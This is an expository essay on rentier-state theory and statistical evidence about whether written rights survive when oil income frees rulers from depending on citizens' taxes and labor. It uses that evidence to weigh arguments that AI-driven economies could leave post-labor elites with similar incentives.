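# Constitutional rights in rentier states as evidence about post-labor elites

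## Rentier states, written rights and the comparison with post-labor elites

A rentier state gets a large share of its revenue from resource rents, paid mostly by foreigners, rather than from taxing its own people. Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are the usual examples. Political scientists took up the idea in the 1970s and have used it mainly to explain why the oil monarchies of the Middle East did not become democracies. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have borrowed it because they expect machines to do most of the work in future economies, and rentier states already have rulers who prosper without most people's labor.

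Nearly all of these states also have a constitution or basic law that lists rights such as fair trials, property and a free press, and sometimes provides for an elected parliament. How those rights have fared is a partial test of whether legal guarantees hold once rulers no longer depend on the cooperation of the people the guarantees protect.

### Rent and the rentier state

In economics, rent is income from owning a scarce resource, beyond the cost of producing it. If a barrel of oil costs ten dollars to raise and sells for seventy, about sixty dollars of the price is rent. Classical economists already treated rent as different from other income. Adam Smith held that high wages and profits cause high prices, whereas high rent results from them, and David Ricardo applied the point to mines. An oil exporter's income can therefore double in a year without anyone in the country working harder.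 Beblawi (1987) begins *The Rentier State in the Arab World* with this history and adds that every economy contains some rent.

Economists of the early twentieth century used "rentier state" for European countries that lent money to governments outside Europe, as the political scientist Michael Ross recounts in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). The Iranian economist Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its present meaning in a 1970 essay on Iran, defining a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from foreign individuals, companies or governments. These rents include oil royalties and fees for pipelines and for passage through the Suez Canal.

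The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi tightened the definition in *The Rentier State* (1987), which he edited with Giacomo Luciani. He kept Mahdavy's requirement that the rent come from abroad. If landlords live on domestic rent, a productive class has to pay it, so the economy as a whole still depends on work. Rent from abroad can support an economy that has no strong productive sector. Beblawi added that only a few people help generate the rent, while the majority distribute or spend it, and that the government is its principal recipient. Rents also have to "predominate", which he called a matter for judgment, without setting a numerical threshold. The Belfer Center (2026) still uses much the same test (external source, little work, government as main recipient), although it also cites the Emirati academic Abdulkhaleq Abdulla, who argues that the Gulf economies are now past both oil and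 rentierism.

Beblawi's definition of a rentier state excludes a country that lives on foreign tourism, even if its beaches are a gift of nature, because most of the population works to earn the money. Ross applies the same reasoning to farm exports, which usually produce no rent, bring their revenue to private sellers and need many workers. Copper and other minerals often qualify, since extraction employs few people and the state can capture the proceeds through export taxes, corporate taxes and state-owned companies. Money that migrants send home comes from abroad but doesn't qualify, because it goes to families rather than the treasury.

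According to Beblawi, oil supplied more than 90 percent of budget revenue and at least 95 percent of exports in the Arab oil states of the 1980s, while no more than 2 to 3 percent of the labor force produced and distributed it. The Carnegie Endowment (2018) describes an unnamed Middle Eastern exporter where oil extraction employs 2 or 3 percent of the workforce and provides perhaps 80 percent of government income. An earlier Carnegie analysis (2008) put petroleum at over 90 percent of Kuwait's government income.

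These shares are approximate and soon go out of date because they change with the oil price. They are also hard to measure. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, points out that governments often conceal or misreport their resource revenue, which reaches them by many routes, including royalties, signing bonuses and the profits of state companies. Researchers often use other measures instead, which can make the same country look quite different. Fuel exports came to 46 percent of Kuwait's GDP in 1995, 34 percent of Saudi Arabia's and 13 percent of Norway's, according to Ross's earlier article. The share of the budget is a better measure of how much a ruler depends on resource revenue.

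Luciani argued that a state that lives on its own economy has to care whether that economy grows. In a passage quoted in Gray's *Towards a Theory of 'Late Rentierism' in the Arab States*, he wrote that a state with income from abroad needs no relationship with its domestic economy beyond allocating money to it. Beblawi similarly described the budgets of the oil states as spending programs with virtually no levy on the population.

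### Written rights and rights in practice

A written, or de jure, right is a guarantee in a constitution, basic law or statute, whether or not anyone observes it. A right in practice, or de facto, is the protection people actually get. Either can exist without the other. A constitution may guarantee a free press in a country where the information ministry shuts newspapers at will, and people may speak fairly freely for years under a ruler who has put nothing in writing. Freedom under such a ruler is not evidence about legal guarantees, because none was made.

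Entrenchment makes a legal provision impossible to change, or harder to change than ordinary law, for instance by requiring a two-thirds vote or a referendum. This protects the provision's text, but a ruler can ignore the provision without amending it.

Much of what rentier states give their citizens is valuable but is not a right. Beblawi described public services in the oil states as adequate and sometimes excellent, at little or no cost to the user, and reported that most citizens who wanted a government job could get one. But he thought that the origin of these benefits in the ruler's benevolence spoiled them. His example is Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait, who wanted to give the notable families a stake in the new state and in the early 1950s had the government buy land at prices that bore hardly any relation to its market value. The families became rich, but they had no claim to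 the money that they could have taken to court. A free clinic or a generous salary provided this way lasts only as long as the ruler finds it useful or feels generous, and the same is true of a newspaper he tolerates. Counting such benefits as rights would make the record of the Gulf monarchies look much better than it is, but the benefits help explain why so few people there pressed for more.

### The comparison as its authors make it

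In their April 2025 essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine begin by asking why powerful actors, such as states, corporations and large bureaucracies, look after ordinary people at all. They answer that people bring in taxes and profits, and can affect who stays in power by voting or threatening revolt. A state that lives on taxes earns more when its citizens are productive, so it builds schools and roads. On their account, it sets up courts that protect property and leaves people free to speak and exchange information for the same reason, so some legal rights are a by-product of the ruler's interest in a taxable population.

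Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do essentially any job a person can, would remove that interest. Drago and Laine think it is more like oil or coal than the steam engine. It takes immense capital to develop, a few companies and states will probably control it, and those who earn rents from it will not need people for revenue. They will face what Drago and Laine call "rentier state-like incentives with far higher stakes". The essay's title plays on the resource curse, the claim that resource wealth tends to harm a country's politics or economy. Drago and Laine expect the new curse to be stronger, since AI does not run out, keeps improving, and can replace people in the army and the civil service as well as in the economy.

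Drago and Laine also name a sign that the curse has taken hold: a country's public accounts come to look more like those of resource-rich states, with AI companies in place of oil. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country (the OECD's members are mostly rich democracies) in 2022. They compare this with the share of state revenue that comes from resources, which they put at about 30 percent in Norway, about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. The resource figures are round and undated. The share alone may also mislead, because Drago and Laine count Norway as a country that escaped the curse, thanks to a democracy and a civil service that were in good order before the oil came.

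They mainly fear that wages, schools and welfare will disappear, and their most striking evidence is about welfare. They quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Both countries had resource rents of slightly more than 8,000 dollars per head between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat from the 1970s on. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand live births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell from 263 to 109 over the same years. Rent alone cannot explain why two rulers with similar incomes treated their subjects so differently. But these figures don't show whether anyone in either country could have enforced a right against the ruler.

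Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) made the other main statement of the comparison a few months earlier, in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. If AI gradually replaces the participants, people could lose their influence without any sudden seizure of power. They also argue that states have depended on citizens for taxes, labor and military service, and that this dependence helped bring about public education and wider political rights.

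Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states to illustrate what happens when a state depends less on its citizens. Citing Beblawi and Luciani, they write that people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and that a state with wealth to hand out can keep the loyalty of social elites and the military. They return to the example when discussing the loss of tax revenue from citizens, arguing that if AI systems come to generate much of the economic value, one of the main drivers of civic participation and democracy may disappear. They do not test the claim about rentier states, but their argument does not rest on it alone, since they also expect AI to reduce the state's need for human soldiers and police.

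They say less about law. They do remark that a state which gets little from average people would lose less by rolling back civil liberties, but their passage on the legal system is mostly about a different danger, that AI will draft and interpret laws too complicated for people to follow.

Both works are mainly about welfare and political voice. Legal guarantees are a narrower subject, worth treating separately because they are supposed to bind a ruler even when the ruler no longer benefits from keeping them. Welfare and rights don't always go together, since much of the Gulf has been well fed without rights and a poor population can have working courts. Anyone who expects a constitution to protect people after their labor has lost its value is relying on its guarantees to bind a post-labor elite, meaning those who control the state or productive capital in an economy where machines do nearly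 all the work.

### Oil income as a natural experiment

In an ordinary experiment, the researcher decides who gets a treatment, ideally at random, and compares them with people who did not get it. A natural experiment is one in which events outside the researcher's control determine who gets the treatment, in a way close enough to chance that the same comparison makes sense. For example, in the American draft lottery of December 1969, the government drew birth dates to set the order in which it would call up young men during the Vietnam War. Economists later compared the earnings of men whose dates had come up early and late.

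Oil has created something like an experiment that no researcher could run, in which a government stops needing its people and we can observe what happens to the constitution. The treatment is a fall in the cooperation share, which is the part of a ruler's income that would be lost if the holders of a right stopped working or paying taxes. In a state that gets 90 percent of its budget from oil, Beblawi's figure, the treasury would lose at most 10 percent if everyone outside the oil industry stopped working and paid nothing while the oil kept flowing. In a country that relies on taxes on wages, sales and profits, the treasury would lose nearly all its revenue in the same stoppage.

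The cooperation share can differ between groups within a country. Oil workers are few, but if they could stop the wells together, most of the budget would depend on them, so a right to strike would give them more leverage over the ruler than it gives schoolteachers. The share also doesn't cover everything a ruler needs from others. Gray argues against the early theorists that even a Gulf monarchy depends on a base level of legitimacy and toleration, and that its capacity for repression is limited however much money it has. A low cooperation share therefore means that the ruler's income is safe from the public, though the public may still threaten the ruler in other ways.

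The outcome to measure is how far written rights are respected in practice. A rentier state can be compared with similar states that have no rents, or with itself before the rents arrived. The second comparison looks cleaner, since a country resembles its own past more than it resembles a neighbor, but it requires that the country had written rights before the rents, and often it had none. Kuwait was spending oil money on land in the early 1950s and adopted its constitution only in 1962. Its history is evidence about whether rights last when a ruler already rich from oil grants them, but not about whether rights outlast the taxes that helped win them, which is the question an established democracy would face if AI took over most of the work. Countries that had working guarantees before they found oil are closer to that case, but there are fewer of them.

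Oil production is not randomly assigned to countries, either. Geology determines where oil exists, but companies and governments decided where to look for it and how fast to pump it, and the kind of government already in place affected those decisions. Almost all the research is observational, as Ross noted in 2015, and scholars still dispute how much of the bad government in oil states is due to oil.

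## Why rulers honour rights when they need people's taxes and work

Drago and Laine assume a state that depends on taxes will protect the people who pay them. But a government controls the police and the army, and could often just take what it wants. Since the 1980s, economists and political scientists have offered several explanations for why rulers would protect taxpayers anyway, most of them based on what a ruler would lose by breaking a promise.

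### Bargaining over taxes

Suppose a medieval king wants money from a farmer and a wool merchant. The farmer's wealth is a field, which he cannot hide or move, but the merchant can send his wool to another port and keep his silver abroad. The king may get nothing if he demands too much from the merchant. He does better to grant some of what the merchant wants, perhaps an end to a costly war or a court that enforces debts, in return for payment.

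Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, turned this reasoning into a formal model to help explain the rise of parliaments in western Europe. In the model, a government that needs revenue defers to the policy preferences of the citizens it wants to tax. Citizens with more mobile assets get a better bargain, even without votes or weapons, because they can move part of the tax base out of the government's reach.

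The farmer pays taxes too but gets much less in return, so Bates and Lien thought the model explained democracy's limits as well as its origins. Concessions go to those who can most easily move their money out of the ruler's reach, and the bargain doesn't oblige the ruler to extend them to anyone else. Workers have a little of the merchant's leverage because they can emigrate or work less, but only if the ruler needs what they produce.

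Boucoyannis (2015), in *No Taxation of Elites, No Representation*, disputes the history behind this account, in which weak kings granted rights because they were short of money. She argues that representation emerged where the state was already strong, and that it began as a legal obligation, not a right. As the title suggests, it depended on whether the crown could tax the elites. Nobles who paid taxes had a reason to support the assembly that set them, and were also best able to stand up to the king. This version is even less encouraging for rentier states, because a monarch with oil doesn't have to tax the great families either. Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim instead paid Kuwait's notables through his land purchases, so the strongest group outside the palace had less reason to fight over the budget.

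Anthonsen, Löfgren and Nilsson (2009), in *Natural Resource Dependency and Quality of Government*, apply the bargaining argument to courts. Taxpayers can demand impartial treatment in return for their money, but oil revenue comes with no such condition, so elites who receive it have no need to limit their own discretion. Anthonsen and her coauthors hypothesize only that heavy dependence on rent makes bad choices more likely, since rent can pay for honest judges as easily as for corrupt ones.

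### Credible promises and the settlement of 1688

A bargain over taxes is weak because the king gets the money first and has to keep his side later. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) examine how seventeenth-century England dealt with this problem. They argue that a constitution works only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that the main parties still have an incentive to keep the bargain after making it.

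Reputation provides some of that incentive, because a king who cheats his lenders will find it harder to borrow again. It fails when the king is fighting for his throne and cares little about loans he may need in ten years. It can also fail when he finds another source of money. Medieval rulers mostly honored their debts, but Edward I of England confiscated the wealth of the Jews in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants had begun to operate on a larger scale. Philip IV of France did the same to the Templars, a wealthy religious order, in similar circumstances. These are the cases in North and Weingast's article that most resemble an oil discovery, because the creditors lost their protection when the crown no longer needed them.

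The early Stuart kings, who ruled England from 1603, were permanently short of money. James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London in 1617 for one year, but did not repay the lenders until 1628. Parliament offered taxes in exchange for limits on royal power, but the kings refused the limits and instead sold monopolies and raised customs duties without consent. A court had ruled against royal monopolies in 1601, and Parliament passed a statute against them in 1624. North and Weingast observe that the crown could still evade these restrictions as long as it did not depend on Parliament for revenue, and that the new customs duties of the 1630s almost allowed it to govern without calling Parliament. Judges were not much of an obstacle, because the king paid them and dismissed chief justices who ruled against him.

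After the revolution of 1688 drove out James II, Parliament took firm control of new taxes and soon gained the right to audit how the crown spent them. The king could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast give two reasons why the new king, William III, kept to these terms. Parliament's side had by then dethroned two kings, so the threat to remove him was credible. Parliament also agreed to provide enough tax revenue, which William badly wanted for a war against France and would have put at risk by breaking the settlement.

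North and Weingast reason that lenders must have come to trust the government, because it borrowed far more at lower interest rates. Government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14 percent in the early 1690s to between 6 and 8 percent by the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s.

Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, summarizes the historians who contest this reading. They say that the most important reforms came gradually before 1688 and that neither interest rates nor the enforcement of property rights improved sharply afterwards. Cox still defends the revolution's importance, but on the basis of different reforms. The critics have a point about timing, because the government was still paying 14 percent on one of its March 1694 loans, more than five years after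 the revolution. The settlement also protected a particular group, the wealthy people Parliament represented, who secured their rights because the crown needed their wealth. People with nothing to tax or lend had no comparable leverage over William.

### Acting together

A ruler can imprison one taxpayer who refuses to pay, but not everyone. The threat to withhold money or support therefore depends on people's ability to act together. *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the protection of rights as a problem of coordination among citizens. *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty* (Weingast 2005) explains this problem using a simple society with one sovereign and two citizens.

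A sovereign won't seize property if he expects his two citizens, Anna and Ben, to resist together, because he would lose power. But resistance requires sacrifice and fails if only one of them attempts it, so each will hold back unless sure that the other will join in. The sovereign can make joint resistance less likely by taking from Anna alone and giving Ben a share. Ben then gains from the seizure, and his only reason to help Anna is that he may be next. Rulers can exploit any division among citizens in this way, such as those between regions or religious groups.

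Anna and Ben can solve this problem by agreeing beforehand on a limit and treating any breach as a reason to resist, whichever of them it hurts. A constitution can supply the limit. If a ministry closes a newspaper, people may disagree about whether the paper deserved it. But if the constitution allows only a court to close a newspaper, and no court has ruled, there is less to argue about, and everyone knows that everyone else can see the breach. On this account, the text restrains the ruler only by signalling to citizens when to resist, so it can work even if no police force is willing to arrest him.

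Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, develop the same idea for law in general. They argue that law coordinates collective punishment, which may simply mean withdrawing cooperation. This punishment works only if it harms the ruler. If he does not need people's work or taxes, they can all agree on what the constitution says and stay home on the same day without doing him much harm.

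### The threat of revolt

People who have no taxes or work to withhold may still revolt. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson put this threat at the center of *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority that only occasionally gets the chance to revolt, perhaps during an economic crisis or after a lost war. The rich would willingly promise to share their wealth to prevent a revolt, but the poor have no reason to believe them, because the danger will soon pass and the rich can then take everything back. Extending the vote is more convincing because it gives the majority a say over policy even after the threat has passed.

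The model implies that people win lasting rights when their power is temporary. If they could threaten a revolt every year, the rich could pay them every year instead of giving up any control. The model also explains how people can win rights without contributing to the treasury, which Bates and Lien's merchants and the lenders of the 1690s could not have done.

The argument still applies to rulers with oil income, but it is weaker for two reasons. A ruler with a steady flow of rent can keep paying people off, so they have more reason to believe his promises of money, and he has less need to promise them power. He can also afford soldiers. North and Weingast think the opposition to Charles I in the 1640s would probably have failed if the English crown had had a standing army like those of France and Spain.

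### Why organizations matter

The law professors Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg argue in their book *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) that organizations do much of the work of telling people that the ruler has violated a right and persuading them that others will protest too. A post on the blog Summary, Judgment, *our theory on how rights matter in a nutshell*, sets out the reasoning. Writing a right into a constitution is rarely enough to change what a government does. Citizens have to agree that the government has violated the right, which is Weingast's coordination problem, and then enough of them have to risk protesting when it would be safer to leave that to others.

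A trade union, political party or church helps with both problems. It can persuade its members that the government went too far, and assure them that others will protest too. Some rights, such as collective bargaining, can't be exercised without such an organization. Chilton and Versteeg call these organizational rights, and they expect governments to respect them more than rights that people exercise individually, such as free speech. The organization fights for these rights because its own existence is at stake, even if it doesn't care about constitutions in general.

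In *Using Large-N Data to Examine the Effect of Constitutional Rights*, Chilton and Versteeg tested this by recording the rights in the constitutions of 194 countries from 1946 to 2016 and looking closely at eight of those rights. For each one, they first compared countries that had it with countries that did not. They then compared the five years before a country adopted the right with the five years after, and compared these countries with others that made no change over the same eleven-year period. Finally, they ran regressions that controlled for other influences. The rights to unionize, to form parties and to practice a religion were associated with better protection in practice. For free speech, freedom of movement, education, healthcare and the ban on torture, little changed after countries adopted them. Chilton and Versteeg had proposed the same distinction in an earlier article on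 six political rights, *Do Constitutional Rights Make a Difference?* (2016).

Chilton and Versteeg say that these regressions cannot establish causation. A country with powerful unions may write the right to unionize into its constitution because the unions demand it, and the unions might have done just as well without the clause. They also describe constitutional rights as speed bumps, which can slow a government down but won't stop one determined to repress.

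Long lists of rights may even do harm. *The Problem of Constitutional Rights Inflation* (Chilton and Versteeg, 2025) examined 96 adoptions of new constitutions and found that countries whose new constitutions were in the top quarter for number of rights later had human rights scores about a third of a standard deviation lower than the others. The proposed explanation, which fits Weingast's theory well, is that a ruler with many rights to choose from can invoke one against another, making it hard for citizens to agree that he has broken the constitution. In Russia, Vladimir Putin's government used constitutional protections for religion, the family and human dignity to justify limits on free speech. This evidence is also observational, so bad governments may just be more likely to adopt long lists, but in either case the length of a bill of rights is a poor guide to how well it protects people.

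The theory of organizational rights implies that unions outside the oil industry have little leverage in rentier states, because unions rely mainly on strikes, which work only if someone needs the strikers' labor. Parties and churches depend less on their members' economic value because they can also bring out voters and crowds.

### The theories in one inequality

The theories fit together, and a simple inequality makes it easier to see how. It is only an illustration: none of these authors proposed it, and nobody has estimated its terms. A ruler keeps a right if

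p(w·s·R + F) + X ≥ G

G is what the ruler gains by breaking the right. R is his revenue, s is the cooperation share of the people who hold the right, and w is the part of their contribution that they would withhold if he broke it. He would therefore lose w·s·R in revenue. F is what a revolt would cost him. p is the chance that people act together, and it multiplies both losses. X is the penalty from outsiders, such as foreign governments or lenders, which applies even if no one at home resists.

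Bates and Lien's argument about mobile assets concerns w, Acemoglu and Robinson focus on F, and Weingast, like Chilton and Versteeg, mostly explains p. The settlement of 1688 rested on both w·s·R and F.

Suppose R is 100, w is 0.3, p is 0.5, F is 4, X is 1 and G is 8. Only the cooperation share changes in the table.

| Cooperation share (s) | Revenue withheld (w·s·R) | Left side | Does the right hold? |
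|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 24 | 15 | Yes |
| 1/3 | 10 | 8 | Just |
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.5 | No |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | No |

The right fails once the cooperation share drops below a third, even though the constitution, the ruler's temptation and the people's ability to organize have not changed. If the share is zero, the right survives only if F reaches 14, three and a half times the assumed value, or if another term changes. For example, a penalty of 6 from outsiders would be enough.

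Better organization protects a constitutional right only up to a point. If people were certain to act together (p = 1), the left side would be exactly 8 at a cooperation share of 0.1, just enough for the right to survive. At a share of zero, it would be only 5, and the right would fail even though everyone resisted.

The example assumes that oil replaces taxes, since total revenue stays at 100. Suppose instead that the ruler still collects 80 from his people while oil raises his total revenue to 800. The cooperation share falls to 0.1, but people can still withhold 24, and the left side remains 15. The right is then in danger only if something else changes. The ruler may mind losing 24 less now that he has 800, or G may rise because power has become more valuable. He may also stop collecting taxes, as the rulers of Beblawi's oil states largely did.

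The terms also depend on each other. Oil money pays for police, who make it harder to organize, and for soldiers, who make a revolt less dangerous to rulers. It also pays for salaries and free services, which leave fewer people wanting to revolt. These effects would make protection fall more steeply than the table shows.

### Do people demand more from a government that taxes them?

In the table, p stays at 0.5 whatever the source of the ruler's income. Many writers on rentier states think that p falls too, because people who pay no taxes take less interest in how the government spends its money. In 2015, Ross listed the mechanisms behind oil's political effects among the field's unsettled questions. Researchers can't easily tell from national statistics what citizens feel entitled to, so several have run experiments.

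In *Keeping the Public Purse*, Paler (2013) ran an experiment within a public awareness campaign with 1,863 citizens in Indonesia. It compared the effects of windfall revenue and taxes on political action, and tested the effects of information. The main finding was that people were more motivated to monitor and punish governments when they paid taxes, according to the Center for Global Development's announcement of a talk on the work, *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*. A later team reran the original data and code and reproduced seven of the eight claims it checked, according to FORRT's entry for the study, *Keeping the Public Purse*. This supports the calculations but doesn't show whether people elsewhere would respond in the same way.

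Lucy Martin found a similar effect in Uganda, where taxation made people more willing to punish leaders. The effect was 30 percent among people with the most experience of paying taxes. She attributes it to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than failing to gain it. When an official steals tax money, people feel a loss because the money was once theirs, whereas they never had the oil revenue that officials steal.

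Jonathan Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) studies a provincial government's new property tax campaign in a large Congolese city, where a random draw decided which of 356 neighborhoods tax collectors would visit. In the neighborhoods they visited, 11.6 percent of owners paid, compared with 0.1 percent in the others. The visits raised political participation, which Weigel measured by attendance at town hall meetings and the submission of evaluations of the government, by about 5 percentage points, or 31 percent. Most people in the visited neighborhoods still paid nothing, so paying cannot fully explain the increase. The campaign also led residents to see the government as more capable and more legitimate, and people may make more demands of a government they think can meet them.

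The main evidence on the other side comes from *Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes in Ghana and Uganda*, a 2019 study by Brandon de la Cuesta, Helen Milner and colleagues. It found that citizens of the two countries were just as ready to demand accountability for public money from oil and foreign aid as for money from taxes. The result may differ from those of the other experiments because a tax collector at the door probably makes a stronger impression than information about where a budget comes from. Also, neither country was a Gulf-style rentier state. Ghana had been producing oil in quantity for less than a decade, and Uganda had found oil but had not started to export it.

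If de la Cuesta and colleagues are right, it is doubtful that oil money makes people stop caring how their rulers spend it. In the inequality, p would then stay the same when the cooperation share fell. The table already assumes this, and the right still fails, because people who are just as angry as before have less to withhold. If Paler, Martin and Weigel are closer to the truth, the right is even less secure. If p dropped from 0.5 to 0.25 at a cooperation share of 0.1, the left side would fall from 4.5 to 2.75.

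All four experiments are about what citizens demand, but the rentier argument also depends on whether rulers need to respond. Ghanaians may demand an account of oil money as firmly as they do for their taxes, but they can't withhold oil money as they can taxes. Evidence on whether rulers need to respond has to come from comparing countries.

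## What statistics show about oil income and rights in practice

Most cross-country studies are about whether oil keeps dictatorships in power. A smaller number are about particular rights, such as a hearing before an independent judge or safety from torture. These are more useful here because a dictatorship can last for decades and still respect some of the rights it has promised.

Researchers often use country fixed effects, a statistical method that removes constant differences between countries, so that each country is compared with its own past and not with other countries. They usually add year fixed effects, which remove whatever affected all countries at once, such as the end of the Cold War. A drawback for this subject is that a state that had plenty of oil and obedient judges throughout the period contributes almost nothing to the result, because neither changed.

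Many of these studies take their ratings from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project in which more than 3,500 experts score countries' political institutions year by year. The scores are informed opinions, so an expert who expects oil dictatorships to have bad courts may rate those courts a little lower for that reason alone.

### Courts as a promise to investors

A dictator loses a useful tool when he lets judges decide for themselves. The military governments of Brazil and Chile used their courts against opponents, and judges can also take the blame for unpopular decisions. Cruz (2023), in *The Political Economy of Judicial Independence Under Authoritarianism*, argues that some dictators accept this loss because independent courts help convince investors that the government won't seize their money, which makes them willing to bring it into the country.

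Cruz's main example is Egypt. Its government had a record of seizing private wealth, so it loosened its control of the courts to attract foreign investors. Opposition groups then used the same courts to challenge its policies. Cruz reasons that a ruler tolerates such challenges only if he needs a private economy to tax. A ruler with oil has another source of money and can keep his judges obedient.

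The argument resembles North and Weingast's account of 1688, with investors in place of the crown's lenders, but it also suggests how people without money might benefit. Cruz thinks investors watch cases unrelated to property, because a ruler who ignores a judgment about a newspaper could just as easily ignore one about a factory. Courts that were independent for investors' sake would then protect newspaper editors too. But Cruz concedes that several autocracies let judges defend property while keeping them away from civil rights, so editors can't count on that protection.

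Cruz tested the theory on autocracies since 1980, using 1,694 country-year observations. Cruz measured oil by proven reserves, the known oil that companies could profitably extract, and judicial independence by a measure that combines expert ratings with other signs of independence in practice. Courts were less independent when reserves were larger, with country and year fixed effects and controls for income, armed conflict, electoral competition and the size of government.

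This effect is statistically clear but small. If Cruz used natural logarithms, as is usual, a tenfold increase in reserves goes with a fall in judicial independence of about 0.05 standard deviations (the typical distance from the average). An armed conflict goes with a fall of 0.12 standard deviations. The estimate doubled when Cruz multiplied reserves by the world oil price, which few governments can influence.

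Another version of the test replaces reserves with the share of government revenue that comes from resources, which is closer to the cooperation share. Courts were again less independent where resources supplied more of the revenue. If Cruz measured the share in percentage points, a rise from 10 to 60 percent of revenue goes with a fall in judicial independence of 0.2 standard deviations, which is no longer trivial. But only 290 observations had the data for this version.

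Cruz found no significant relationship between reserves and courts in democracies and concluded that the problem is specific to autocracies. But the estimates were -0.01 for democracies and -0.02 for autocracies, each with a standard error of 0.004, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

*Constraining the Executive in Petrostates* (Smith Bravo 2021), a doctoral dissertation like Cruz's study, provides better evidence that oil income per person affects dictatorships and democracies differently. It tested this directly in 156 countries from 1960 to 2014, using a V-Dem index of how far judges constrain the government, which runs from 0 to 1. In civilian dictatorships, an increase of one standard deviation in oil income went with a fall of about 0.026 in the index the following year, while in democracies oil made practically no difference. That fall is about 6 percent of the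 gap between the average civilian dictatorship, which scores 0.36, and the average democracy, which scores 0.77.

Smith Bravo describes the effect as strongest in civilian dictatorships, but its estimates for military regimes and monarchies are nearly identical. The estimate for monarchies is also the least certain, which is a problem for a theory that began with the Gulf. One reason may be that Smith Bravo measured each country's oil income against its own history, so a modest swing in a minor producer counts as much as a boom in Kuwait.

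Oil states do need some investors, especially foreign oil companies. Smith Bravo suggests that this is why several of them agree to settle oil disputes through international arbitration. A foreign company can then enforce its contract without the government having to give its own citizens an independent court. If so, these governments protect the people whose cooperation they need, and the arrangement does not help Cruz's editor.

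### Torture, killing and political imprisonment

Repression costs a government money, because people in prison, in hiding or dead don't produce anything to tax. DeMeritt and Young (2013), in *A political economy of human rights*, argue that this cost is lower for a state that doesn't rely on its citizens for revenue. They therefore expect such a state to be more willing to use torture, killings and political imprisonment, and to use them indiscriminately. They found support for this in data from many countries.

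Unlike Weingast's account, their reasoning doesn't require citizens to agree to withhold money from the ruler, because the ruler's own violence destroys the revenue. Even a divided and frightened population therefore has some protection as long as the government's revenue depends on its work, but oil income removes that protection too.

However, some of the link between oil and repression may have a different cause. *Oil discoveries, civil war, and preventive state repression* uses data on newly proved reserves and finds that governments repress more in the years between discovering oil and getting access to it. The money has not yet arrived in those years, so the government still depends on its people as much as before, unless it can borrow against the oil. The study's explanation is that rebels know the government will soon be richer and harder to beat, so they have a reason to fight now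 and the government has a reason to strike first.

Who buys the oil may also affect human rights. Bader and Daxecker (2015), in *A Chinese Resource Curse?*, compare countries that depend on selling oil to the United States with those that depend on selling it to China. They argue, against the common view, that dependence on the United States has been worse for human rights. If they are right, outside pressure is less likely to replace the pressure that taxpayers no longer exert, because a government that needs another country's oil has a reason to overlook how that country treats prisoners.

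### Property

In *Oil Wealth and Property Rights*, de Soysa, Krieger and Meierrieks (2020) explain why a ruler with oil might not want to protect property, even though secure property makes a country richer. Secure property lets new industries grow, and their owners could become rivals to the people who control the oil. The oil elite therefore prefers weak property rights, and it can afford to compensate its supporters for the slower growth.

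The study covers 156 countries between 1960 and 2014 and uses a V-Dem index of people's ability to acquire, own, inherit and sell property. It measures oil wealth by the value of production per person. More oil wealth was associated with weaker property rights in a model with country and year fixed effects and controls that include democracy and infant mortality (a stand-in for economic development). It was also associated with more favors for the government's supporters and more exclusion of people from state jobs and business opportunities.

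The study's main strength is that it tries to rule out the reverse explanation, that weak property rights affect oil production. De Soysa and his coauthors use instruments, which are factors that change a country's oil wealth but should affect its property rights only through that wealth. One is natural disasters in other oil-producing countries. If a hurricane shuts down wells in one country, another country's oil becomes more valuable, whatever the state of its courts. The other instruments are unexpected discoveries and the size of reserves in earlier years. The result held with each instrument, although earlier reserves are the least convincing because governments influence how much companies explore for oil.

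Cruz expects the same outcome as de Soysa and colleagues, but for a different reason. In terms of the earlier inequality, Cruz's dictator loses less by breaking a right because the cooperation share is lower. In the property study by de Soysa and colleagues, the elite also gains more by breaking it, so G rises. This extra gain depends on who might become a rival, and a ruler could have it even if he still collected taxes.

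### The press, parliaments and civil liberties

The evidence on press freedom is weaker. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argued in 2009 that dictators may tolerate fairly free media to find out which officials are incompetent or corrupt. A dictator with oil needs this information less, because his revenue depends less on how well officials govern. Using data on many countries over time, with country fixed effects, they found that the media were less free in oil-rich countries, especially undemocratic ones. Ross listed the study in 2015 among the evidence that oil makes autocracies more autocratic.

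Smith Bravo examined 156 countries over fifty years and could not confirm that oil income leads rulers to restrict the press. Oil income had no reliable effect on V-Dem's index of free expression in any kind of regime. The index also covers private conversation about politics and academic and cultural work, so a government might silence newspapers without lowering the country's score much. Even so, if oil reliably led rulers to restrict the press, some sign of it should have appeared in that much data.

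Smith Bravo also found no effect on parliaments' power to check the government, but only after controlling for whether a country was a democracy or some type of dictatorship. Without those controls, higher oil income was associated with weaker parliaments. Adding them cut the estimate by more than half, and it was no longer statistically significant. If oil helps dictatorships survive, and dictatorships have weak parliaments, controlling for the type of regime hides part of the harm oil does to parliaments.

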